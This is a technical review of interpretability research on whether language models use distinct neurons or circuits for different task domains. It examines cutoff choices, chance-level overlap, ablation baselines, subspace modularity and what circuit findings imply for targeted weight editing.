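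Han and colleagues suggest that intelligent systems in general specialise because separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other, and keep training on one kind of problem from overwriting what the system has learned about another. One other explanation for specialised brain regions is that they save energy, because fewer neurons have to be active at once. This can't explain why a language model specialises, because the model uses no extra energy when more of its neurons are active.

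Formal reasoning dominates the averages because it supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the within-domain overlap would be about 11% and the accuracy drop about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also near-duplicates, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. But the within-domain overlap was significantly higher in each domain separately, and the difference in ablation effects was significant for every domain except social reasoning.

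### The same comparison at four cutoffs

Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with stricter and looser cutoffs.

| Share of neurons kept | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The significance test compared the real domains with 10,000 random reassignments of the tasks to domains. At every cutoff, the difference between within-domain and between-domain overlap was larger for the real domains than for almost any random assignment (p < 0.0001). The size of the difference still depends on the cutoff, because overlap between domains more than quadruples from the strictest cutoff to the loosest, while overlap within domains stays between about 10% and 14%.

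Their explanation is that the strongest neurons are the most specialised, and a looser cutoff adds weaker neurons that many tasks share. They add that some of the decline is mathematically inevitable, because any two sets drawn from the same neurons overlap more as they grow. This second effect is easy to calculate.

### How much two random sets overlap

As with the random circuits in the previous section, two random sets that each contain a share $p$ of the neurons have an expected Jaccard overlap, $E[J]$, of $p/(2-p)$. For small sets this is about half of $p$. Ecologists face the same problem when they ask whether two species live on the same islands more often than chance would predict. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove a general version for sets of different sizes:

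$$E[J] = \frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_A + p_B - p_A\,p_B}.$$

With these formulas, we can compare the observed overlaps with chance.

| Share of neurons kept | Overlap expected by chance | Between domains, as a multiple of chance | Within a domain, as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 96 | 512 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 60 | 258 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9 | 20 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4 | 5.5 |

Chung and colleagues recommend subtracting the chance level from an observed overlap. At the 5% cutoff, this leaves an overlap of 11.5% within domains and 7.6% between them, which raises the ratio from 1.4 to 1.5. By this measure, chance explains very little of the ratio's fall from 5.4. Most of the fall reflects a real difference between the neurons at the top of the rankings and those further down.

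### Largely distinct and far more shared than chance

These percentages are easier to understand as numbers of neurons. Two sets of $k$ neurons each, with a Jaccard overlap of $J$, share $2kJ/(1+J)$ neurons. The table applies the average overlaps to a model with 1.31 million MLP neurons, the number in the smallest of the six models.

| Share kept | Neurons per task | Shared with a task in the same domain | Shared with a task in another domain | Shared by chance |
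|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 655 | 149 | 31 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 1,311 | 300 | 76 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 13,107 | 2,340 | 1,180 | 131 |
| 5% | 65,536 | 16,200 | 12,100 | 3,280 |

At the 0.1% cutoff, each task's list contains 1,311 neurons, and two tasks from different domains share 76 of them. It is fair to say that the tasks rely on largely distinct neurons, since 94% of each list is absent from the other. But they also share far more neurons than chance would predict, since two random lists of the same size would have only one or two in common.

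Tasks from the same domain also have largely different lists of neurons. They share 300 of the 1,311 neurons on each list, which is less than a quarter. The domains are distinct in these data because tasks share more neurons within a domain than across domains.

Loosening the cutoff increases the amount of sharing that follows domain boundaries, even though this becomes a smaller part of all sharing. At 0.1%, a task shares about 220 more neurons with a task in its own domain than with one in another domain. At 5%, it shares about 4,100 more. Most of the neurons involved rank below the main cutoff.

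The chance level depends on the assumption that every neuron is equally likely to enter a set, but Han and colleagues select only neurons with positive scores. If the same half of the neurons had positive scores for every task, a top-0.1% set would contain 0.2% of the available neurons, and the chance level would double to 0.1%. The observed 3.0% would still be 30 times as high. At the 5% cutoff, each set would contain 10% of the available neurons, and the observed 10.2% would be about twice the chance level of 5.3%. If the half with positive scores in one task were unrelated to the half in another, the chance level wouldn't change.

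The selected neurons also cluster in the middle and later layers in every domain. If they all came from the same third of the model, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.15% at the 0.1% cutoff and 8.1% at the 5% cutoff. Overlap at strict cutoffs therefore still exceeds chance, but at 5% this clustering could explain part of the excess.

### Accuracy after ablation

Overlap between lists doesn't measure how much the neurons on them matter. Han and colleagues repeated the ablation experiments at all four cutoffs in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four domains with equal weight.

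| Share of neurons ablated | Tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

The ratio falls by a factor of five, but the difference nearly doubles, so the same experiment could be used to claim that specialisation fades at looser cutoffs or that it grows. The ratio measures selectivity, meaning how much of the harm falls on the intended domain, and selectivity clearly declines. Going from 1% to 5% lowers scores by another 14.0 points on tasks in the same domain and another 10.4 on tasks in other domains, so the extra neurons are only slightly selective. These figures may understate their selectivity, because performance can't fall much further on a task that the model already fails.

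All these figures come from ablation with corrupted values, which can exaggerate a neuron's importance through an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. At the 0.1% cutoff, the researchers also replaced activations with means and with zeros. Each cell below gives the fall in accuracy on tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Corrupted values | Means | Zeros |
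|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In every row, replacing the neurons harms their own domain more than other domains, whichever replacement value is used. But with means or zeros, the average harm within a domain is only about a quarter as large as in the original experiment. Mean-ablating the physical-reasoning neurons lowers performance on other physical tasks by 1.8 points, so the model can do nearly all of its physical reasoning without them. Most of the original 14.9-point drop came from giving the model evidence for the wrong answer.

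The main experiment might have missed harm to other domains, because replacing activations with corrupted values can't show whether a task depends on neurons that behave the same on both prompts. Zero ablation removes those neurons' contributions too, and the harm to other domains was still below one point for each set of neurons. At this cutoff, at least, the selectivity isn't a side effect of using paired prompts.

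The researchers changed the cutoff again when they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Setting the language neurons to zero produced an answer with sound physics but faulty grammar, while setting the physical-reasoning neurons to zero left the grammar intact but made the physics wrong. To make the errors visible in a single answer, they ablated the top 5% of neurons for each domain, 50 times as many as in the main analysis. The example covers only one question and one model, and at that cutoff ablating a task's neurons lowers accuracy in other domains by an average of 16.6 points.

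### Whether the prompts alone could explain the pattern

Two tasks from the same domain might share neurons because their prompts use similar words, even if the tasks share no reasoning. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, for example, while social tasks mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways.

The same clustering algorithm recovered the four domains better from the neurons than from any of four standard measures of how similar the prompts were in meaning or vocabulary.

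| Basis for grouping the tasks | Match with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B | 0.04 |

They also used regression to estimate how much being in the same domain predicts overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. The effect was significant with all four similarity measures, but it was much smaller with sentence embeddings (coefficient 0.14) than with the others (0.38 to 0.47), so similarity in meaning probably accounts for some of the pattern. These controls also compare only the prompts, not the answers. Most arithmetic answers are numbers, for example, and neurons that promote number tokens just before the answer would raise the overlap between arithmetic tasks even if the calculations had nothing in common.

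The other control was GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It got both prompts right in 77% of language pairs but in only 3–9% of pairs in the three reasoning domains, where it usually failed by preferring the same answer to both prompts. If the datasets or the method alone produced the pattern, GPT-2 should show it too. Its within-domain overlap was 2.67 times its between-domain overlap, compared with an average of 4.4 times for the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.57, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Han and colleagues conclude that the three reasoning domains separate only in models that can do the tasks.

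The ratios support this less clearly than that comparison suggests. When the researchers left out the social tasks instead, GPT-2's ratio rose to 4.36, about the same as the large models' average. A ratio can rise just because its denominator is close to zero. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the two overlaps was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in every large model. The researchers call GPT-2's difference an order of magnitude weaker, but it is about half the lowest value among the large models.

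The cutoff also complicates the comparison between GPT-2 small and the larger models. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% contains only 37, whereas the larger models' lists contain over 1,300. With lists of 37, one more or one fewer shared neuron changes the overlap by more than a percentage point. The GPT-2 control shows that the datasets don't automatically produce four clean groups, but it can't show that the groups in larger models reflect reasoning. GPT-2 mostly fails to respond to the difference between the two prompts, and a model that responded to it for a shallower reason might produce the same groups.

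### Other sweeps and other cutoffs

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) independently found the same trend with a different way of scoring neurons. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, they examined six models whose MLP layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. They scored a neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, not by its effect on a particular answer, and kept the top neurons in each layer. They then compared the top neurons for two text samples from the same domain, and for samples from different domains, such as medicine and code. They measured overlap as the number of shared neurons divided by the size of one set, so the overlap expected by chance is $p$, about twice the Jaccard figure expected by chance. These are the averages over the six models.

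| Share of neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Chance | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56.8% | 10.1% | 1% | 5.6 | 46.7 |
| 3.125% | 63.1% | 14.5% | 3.1% | 4.4 | 48.6 |
| 6.25% | 66.8% | 18.8% | 6.25% | 3.6 | 48.0 |
| 12.5% | 71.3% | 26.5% | 12.5% | 2.7 | 44.8 |

The ratio again falls as the cutoff loosens, but this time the difference barely changes. The same-domain figures are much higher than Han and colleagues', partly because they come from comparing two samples of similar text instead of two different tasks. The different-domain figures are surprisingly close to theirs. At a 1% cutoff, Han and colleagues found a 4.7% Jaccard overlap between domains, which means that two tasks from different domains share about 9% of their neurons.

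Two samples may share neurons simply because they rely on the same experts, so Zhou and colleagues also calculated a stricter chance level, the overlap expected from choosing neurons at random while keeping the number from each expert fixed. At the 6.25% cutoff, this raised the expected same-domain overlap from 6.25% to at least 17% in every model, but the observed overlap was still 22 to 40 percentage points higher.

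The format of a task mattered as well as its subject. Two samples in the same format shared 61–67% of their neurons on average. If one sample was multiple-choice and the other wasn't, they shared 35%, even when both were about the same subject. Seven of the nine physical tasks of Han and colleagues use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, so the template may account for some of the overlap between those tasks. Three of the social tasks also start with two solved examples, which could raise the overlap between the physical and social domains.

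*RACE* (2026) compares the neurons with the highest scores for reasoning, code and general text. With a 1% cutoff, 8.5% of the MLP neurons selected for any of the three domains were selected for all three, and this share rose with looser cutoffs. The 8.5% is numerically similar to the pairwise overlaps above, but the chance level is different for three lists: random lists of this length would have only about 0.003% of their neurons in common. Interpreting an overlap percentage therefore requires knowing the number of lists as well as their length.

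Researchers can also set the cutoff by performance. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses the smallest circuit of edges that is at least 85% faithful for each of ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks test the form of language, such as grammar, and the others test its use, such as recalling facts or keeping track of objects. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two of the others, and 0.11 between tasks from different groups. These overlaps give little evidence of a separate language system.

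This rule removes the arbitrary percentage but makes the circuits different sizes. They ranged from 0.71% of the model's edges for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for a task about the colours of objects, and two circuits of those sizes can't have an overlap above 0.24. The researchers also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for language form did better on other tasks about form than on the rest, which suggests some separation that the count of shared edges didn't show.

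Li and Subramani kept a neuron only if it was in the top 10% for at least half of a task's examples. They found almost no overlap in neurons between tasks, except between two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. But they found heavy overlap in attention heads and MLP blocks, even between unrelated tasks.

### The part of the claim that the cutoff sets

In the data of Han and colleagues, tasks from the same domain overlap 5.4 times as much as tasks from different domains at one cutoff, but only 1.4 times as much at another. If the lists included every neuron, the ratio would be 1. Nothing in the models makes 0.1% the right cutoff, so the claim that domains rely on largely distinct neurons is incomplete without the cutoff used.

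Tasks from the same domain overlapped more than tasks from different domains at every cutoff tested, even though the number of neurons varied a hundredfold. At the main cutoff, the ablation results showed a difference in the same direction with all three replacement values. These data suggest that a task's neurons tend to be more useful to tasks of the same kind, and that this tendency is strongest among the highest-scoring neurons. The data don't support dividing the neurons into four completely separate groups, since the domains share thousands of neurons when the lists are long enough to include them.

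## Why attention heads and neurons give opposite answers

Whether two tasks seem to share components depends on the size of the components as well as the cutoff. Li and Subramani analysed the same models and tasks at two sizes, small (neurons) and large (whole attention heads and MLP blocks), and got opposite answers.

### One procedure, two sizes of component

Their six tasks are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and easy and hard science exam questions. The five models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers used EAP-IG or RelP to score every node on each of 1,000 examples, and kept the top 10% for each example. The task's circuit is the set of nodes that were in the top 10% for at least half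 of the examples. They then set those nodes to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

Removing any large part of a model does some harm, so they also ablated a control set of random nodes from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of the control, divided by the full model's accuracy. If the full model scores 90%, and accuracy falls to 80% without the control nodes and 35% without the circuit, necessity is 45/90, or 0.5.

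| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across examples. This contrast holds for both scoring methods and both ablation baselines.

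This pattern doesn't hold for every task. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) didn't change accuracy on that task. Ablating any of the circuits for logical expressions also had little effect, perhaps because some of the models scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

The 29.4-point gap also describes only a small part of what EAP-IG selected. In a typical example, about 96% of the top-scoring neurons didn't recur often enough to enter the task's circuit, so the ablation experiment didn't test them.

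High reuse doesn't show that a model has learned a task. Li and Subramani followed a sixth model, OLMo-2-1B, through about 4 trillion tokens of training. Reuse of heads and MLP blocks was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance.

### How much of the model each circuit removes

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are much larger than circuits made of neurons. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 nodes. EAP-IG ranks nearly all the MLP blocks above nearly all the heads, so almost all of the roughly 23 nodes in each resulting circuit are MLP blocks. Ablating one of these circuits deletes most of the model's MLP neurons. The neuron circuits in the same model contain about 2,200 neurons on average, less than 1% of the total.

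Unsurprisingly, a model fails at any task without most of its MLP blocks. The high overlap between these circuits is also unsurprising. Two tasks' circuits in Gemma 2 2B share about 20 nodes, but two random sets of 23 of the model's 26 MLP blocks would also share about 20 (23 × 23 / 26 ≈ 20). The overlap shows that EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks at this cutoff, but it is almost no evidence of which blocks the tasks have in common.

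The evidence of sharing is better in the other models. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, so a top-10% circuit can include both. Its circuits have about 58 nodes, and two of them share about 30. Random circuits with the same mix of heads and blocks would share about 17.

The large circuits also undermine the control. According to the published circuit sizes, every EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP blocks contained more than half of the model's MLP blocks, so too few were left outside the circuit to build a control of the same size and type. The average necessity of 0.56 may therefore partly reflect a control that removed less of the model. RelP's circuits in the two Gemma models contain few enough MLP blocks for a proper match, and their necessity was only 0.11 and 0.08. This problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which doesn't use the control.

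But specificity depends on the cutoff. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons in each example instead of the top 10%, the gap for neuron circuits fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. At a 1% cutoff, even the addition circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were specific in most models.

### How both results can be true

Suppose two tasks each depend on 100 neurons scattered at random over 26 MLP blocks, and the tasks share no neurons. On average, each task will have at least one neuron in about 25.5 of the blocks. The expected overlap between the two tasks' circuits is then about 0.96 if the circuits are made of blocks, but 0 if they are made of neurons.

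The same arithmetic applies across examples of one task. If every example used a different 100 neurons, nearly every block would still appear in nearly every example's circuit. The two measurements would be compatible, even though the blocks would look consistent and the neurons inconsistent.

Some components do seem to have general roles. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits have 17 nodes in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani examined the other three, which are attention heads. One sends 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, which suggests it is mostly idle. Another attends to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. The third attends unusually strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

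They also tested whether the components that two circuits don't share are specific to their tasks. For each pair of tasks, they separately ablated the shared nodes and the nodes found in only one of the circuits, this time using only nodes that appeared in every example. On every task except addition, ablating the shared nodes did the most damage, and ablating the nodes exclusive to one task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Ablating the nodes exclusive to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks. Addition therefore has some fairly specific large components, which the average hides.

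### Features instead of neurons

A neuron may not be the right unit, because it can respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are networks that represent a model's internal state at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, in which case features might be both consistent and specific.

Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, and features behaved much like neurons. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Reuse was higher for features, at 17.3% compared with 9.4%, but most of the difference came from the addition task. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits, with 226 features on average. These results cover one model, and the autoencoders reproduced its internal states imperfectly. During ablation,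 the researchers left in place whatever the features missed, so the model could still use it.

On IOI, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, but removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. Low consistency may therefore reflect the variety of a task's content, since a model could follow the same procedure for "Mary" and "Tom" but use different features for the two names.

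### The same task under two scoring methods

EAP-IG and RelP often select different heads and MLP blocks for the same task. Their circuits for the same task have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56. A circuit's contents can therefore depend more on the method than on the task. For neurons, the overlap between methods is even lower, at 0.16.

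Much of this disagreement comes from the types of component that each method selects. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits, whereas RelP selects many more heads. RelP also selects more components from later layers. The setup may also contribute, because RelP used slopes only at the corrupted prompt, which can change the scores of redundant components.

Using only one method, researchers can't tell whether two circuits overlap because the tasks share mechanisms or because the method tends to score certain components highly. With RelP, the average overlap between tasks was about 0.38 instead of 0.56. It fell to almost zero when Li and Subramani kept only the nodes that appeared in every example. The same change had little effect on the overlap between EAP-IG circuits in most models. Claims about how much two tasks share therefore need to be tested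 with at least two scoring methods. The contrast between large components and neurons is better supported because it appeared with both methods.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Mahowald and colleagues (2024) suggested that language models might reason better if they had a separate language network, as the human brain seems to. They distinguished formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world).

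Hanna and colleagues looked for this division in the ten-task study described earlier. Their formal tasks include subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". Their functional tasks include IOI, Greater-Than, recalling capital cities and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits for formal tasks had little in common even with each other. If the models had a language network, these circuits would overlap strongly with each other and little with the functional ones.

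Every MLP block appeared in every circuit, and most of the edges common to all the circuits ran from one MLP block to another, at all depths of the model. Hanna and colleagues call this an MLP backbone and think it accounts for most of the overlap. But when they excluded the common edges, the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

The use of English in the functional tasks probably doesn't explain why their circuits overlap with formal ones. Hanna and colleagues tested this by adding two tasks without sentences, symbolic arithmetic and repeating a random token. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

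The clearest evidence for a division came from running one task's circuit on another task and measuring cross-task faithfulness, the share of the second task's performance that the circuit recovers.

| Circuit and task | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

A clustering algorithm given these scores put the formal tasks in a group of their own, which it hadn't done with the overlaps. The separation was clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with circuits of whole nodes, and with circuits of individual entries in each node's output vector. They call these entries neurons, but they aren't the MLP neurons that Li and Subramani counted. The effect is small in absolute terms, since a typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of the performance on another formal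 task. It supports a loose similarity between formal tasks more than a single language module.

Cross-task faithfulness gives more weight to edges that matter for the second task, which a count of shared edges does not. Like ordinary faithfulness, it can also be higher when a circuit leaves out components that hurt performance on that task.

### Doubts about an artificial language network

Other researchers have used zero ablation to report language networks in models. According to Hanna and colleagues, Zhang et al. (2024) identified a "core linguistic region" of weights and found that setting them to zero damages performance in many languages. Hanna and colleagues object that these researchers didn't check whether the damage was limited to language. The damage may also come from the abnormal state that zero ablation creates.

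AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) used a method from brain imaging to select the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, then showed that setting those neurons to zero damaged the model. Hanna and colleagues point out that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Such neurons are likely to show large differences between almost any two kinds of text, and even rounding their values can ruin a model's performance. The neurons selected as the supposed language network might therefore be largely these outliers.

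Outliers could plausibly explain the result, but the argument isn't enough to conclude that they do. A control with neurons of similar size would help settle this. The objection is weaker against Han and colleagues' result. Removing outliers that the whole model depends on should have harmed every domain, but zeroing their language neurons lowered accuracy on other domains by less than one point.

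### What a shared component shows

Earlier studies treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. As Li and Subramani recount, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for Coloured Objects. In that task, a model reads a list such as "an orange textbook, a red puzzle, and a purple cup" and must give the colour of one item. Both tasks involve picking the right word from earlier in the prompt, so a common method is plausible.

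Li and Subramani object that a component may appear in both circuits because every task needs it. Comparing the pair's overlap with that of unrelated tasks can help to test this explanation. In their larger models, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for IOI, Coloured Objects and the box-tracking task had an average overlap of 0.27, well above the median of 0.11 for all pairs. This supports the view that these tasks have more in common than the components every task needs.

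Even then, two tasks can use a component's output in different ways. In the three-node network from the introduction, both behaviours use the information in P but combine it with information from other nodes by different rules.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, found a similar gap between shared parts and shared abilities. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten string operations, such as copying, reversing and repeating. For each operation, they learned a mask that selected which individual activations to keep, and they replaced the rest with their means. The resulting circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the activations.

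| Circuit | Tested on | Jaccard overlap of the two circuits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Swapping the first and last items | 0.42 | 1% |
| Swap | Reversing | 0.42 | 27% |
| Repeat | Copying | 0.27 | 90% |
| Copy | Repeating | 0.27 | 0% |

The reverse and swap circuits share more activations than the repeat and copy circuits do, but the repeat circuit does the copy task much better than the reverse and swap circuits do each other's tasks. The repeat circuit can copy because repeating a string includes copying it, even though the copy circuit can't do the repeat task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference.

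Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits. On "echo", which copies a string and adds its last item again, the repeat circuit scored 6% and the reverse circuit scored 0%, but the combined circuit scored 78%. Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign of some modularity. But the combined circuit may have scored higher simply because it contains more of the full model, which could already echo strings almost perfectly. Searches with zero ablation and mean ablation also selected noticeably different activations, so the circuits depended on the choice of baseline.

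### Modules that don't line up with neurons

All these comparisons assume that a module is a set of components. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that two functions can be separate even if every neuron takes part in both. They describe three kinds of modularity:

- *Unit-level modularity* means that the functions use separate neurons.
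- *Orthogonal modularity* means that a rotation of the network's internal state puts the functions into separate sets of coordinates.
- *Linear modularity* allows any reversible linear transformation, including stretching and shearing, within a limit on how much it distorts the state.

The definitions are nested because reordering neurons is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, which is a special case of an invertible linear one.

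Suppose *a* represents the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, *b* represents the sentence's tense, and two neurons output *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Removing either neuron damages the information about both. But *a* lies along the direction (1, 1) and *b* along (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so a rotation can separate them, and deleting *a* then leaves *b* intact.

Now suppose the neurons output *a* + *b* and *b*. The directions for *a* and *b* are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. No rotation gives *a* and *b* separate coordinates, but subtracting the second neuron's output from the first gives *a*. The two functions are therefore linearly separable but not orthogonal.

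To find such subspaces, Saha and colleagues train a matrix $Q$ that turns the network's state $h$ into

$$Qh = [z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}],$$

where $z_A$ should be enough for function A and $z_B$ for function B. They test the result by setting $z_A$ or $z_B$ to zero, transforming the state back and letting the network continue. Their score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy, minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with a minimum of 0. For example, if removing $z_A$ lowers accuracy by 60 points on A and 10 on B, and removing $z_B$ lowers it by 50 points on B and 5 on A, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

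### What the ablations found

Saha and colleagues ran this test on small recurrent networks with 256 neurons. Some of the networks learned eleven tasks from neuroscience. The main comparison was between responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. The networks used either the softplus or tanh function to compute each neuron's output. Another set of tanh networks learned to judge either motion or colour, depending on a cue.

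| Network and functions | Separate neurons | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

In the motion and colour tanh networks, removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, about chance, while accuracy on colour fell only to 84%. Removing the colour subspace mainly reduced accuracy on colour. Someone who examined only neurons would miss this separation and call both kinds of tanh network non-modular.

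The controls show that the method doesn't find modules everywhere, so the transformation's flexibility can't explain the positive results by itself. In the motion and colour networks, random transformations with the same amount of distortion scored 0.0009 on average, and transformations trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the real ones. The method also found almost no separation between tasks that share their core computation, with scores of at most 0.052 even at the most favourable settings.

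The evidence from language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues trained subspaces for syntax and meaning in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, then checked which sentences were closest to each other in each subspace. They write in their abstract that syntax and semantics dissociate "under subspace ablation", but they didn't ablate the subspaces and measure what the models could still do. A score of 0 means both subspaces are equally good at finding sentences with the same structure, and 1 means only the syntax subspace can find them. In GPT-2 XL, the score was 0 for separate neurons, 0.85 for orthogonal subspaces and 0.95 for linear ones.

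This shows that information about syntax and meaning can be separated, but the model may not use it separately. In the recurrent networks, for example, a standard method found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well and another that did the same for colour, yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Counting neurons can therefore understate modularity, as it does in the tanh networks, or overstate it. For example, if a search of the three-node network returns {Q} for verbs, the verb and pronoun circuits share no nodes, even though P and Q carry the same information. The neuron circuits in Li and Subramani's study have almost no overlap, but the tasks may still share information that different neurons carry, or share neurons that fell below the cutoff.

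## What a circuit finding licenses for targeted editing

A circuit study can show that a component carries a behaviour on a particular set of prompts. An engineer who wants to edit the model also needs to know that changing the component's weights will change this behaviour and no other. The study's finding doesn't imply this, and researchers have disputed since 2023 how much localising a behaviour helps with editing it.

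### What an edit requires

An ablation changes a component's output only on the prompts in the study. An edit changes the component's weight matrix $W$, which the model uses on every prompt. If the component's input on prompt $x$ is $h(x)$, an edit $\Delta W$ changes its output by

$$\Delta W\, h(x).$$

The edit leaves other behaviours unchanged only if this change is close to zero on their prompts or has no effect on later layers. A circuit identifies $W$ but gives no information about $h(x)$ on prompts outside the study.

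The engineer therefore needs four further premises:

- *Specificity.* Other behaviours must not depend on what the edit changes. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks often fail this condition, as Li and Subramani found.
- *Coverage.* The behaviour must run through the same component when the prompt has a different wording or format.
- *No backup routes.* Nothing else in the model may take over after the edit, as the backup heads do in IOI.
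- *A link from activations to weights.* The component's own weights must produce the behaviour. A head that copies a fact from an earlier layer carries the fact in its activations, but its weights only do the copying. Changing them could affect every fact that the head copies.

### An edit that passes on one task and fails on another

Suppose a model follows British usage and continues "The team" with "are", and an engineer wants it to use "is" instead. One component determines whether the model treats a subject as plural. Its output is $w \cdot h$, with $w = (2, 1)$, and a positive output means plural. The model also uses this output to choose between "they" and "it".

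On "The team", the component's input is (1, 0) and its output is 2. A circuit study would correctly report that this component carries the behaviour, because replacing its output with a negative number makes the model choose "is". The smallest weight change that changes the output to −1 is (−3, 0). The engineer could also choose (−3, 4), which has no effect on the pronoun prompt in the last row.

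| Prompt | Input | Before the edit | After (−3, 0) | After (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The team" | (1, 0) | 2, "are" | −1, "is" | −1, "is" |
| "Yesterday the team" | (0.6, 0.8) | 2, "are" | 0.2, "are" | 3.4, "are" |
| "The players lost because" | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2, "they" | −0.2, "it" | 2.2, "they" |

The smallest edit works on the prompt it was made for, but it causes the model to call the players "it". The model also still says "are" when the prompt is reworded to begin with "Yesterday". The other edit keeps the pronoun correct but makes the model's output on the reworded prompt worse.

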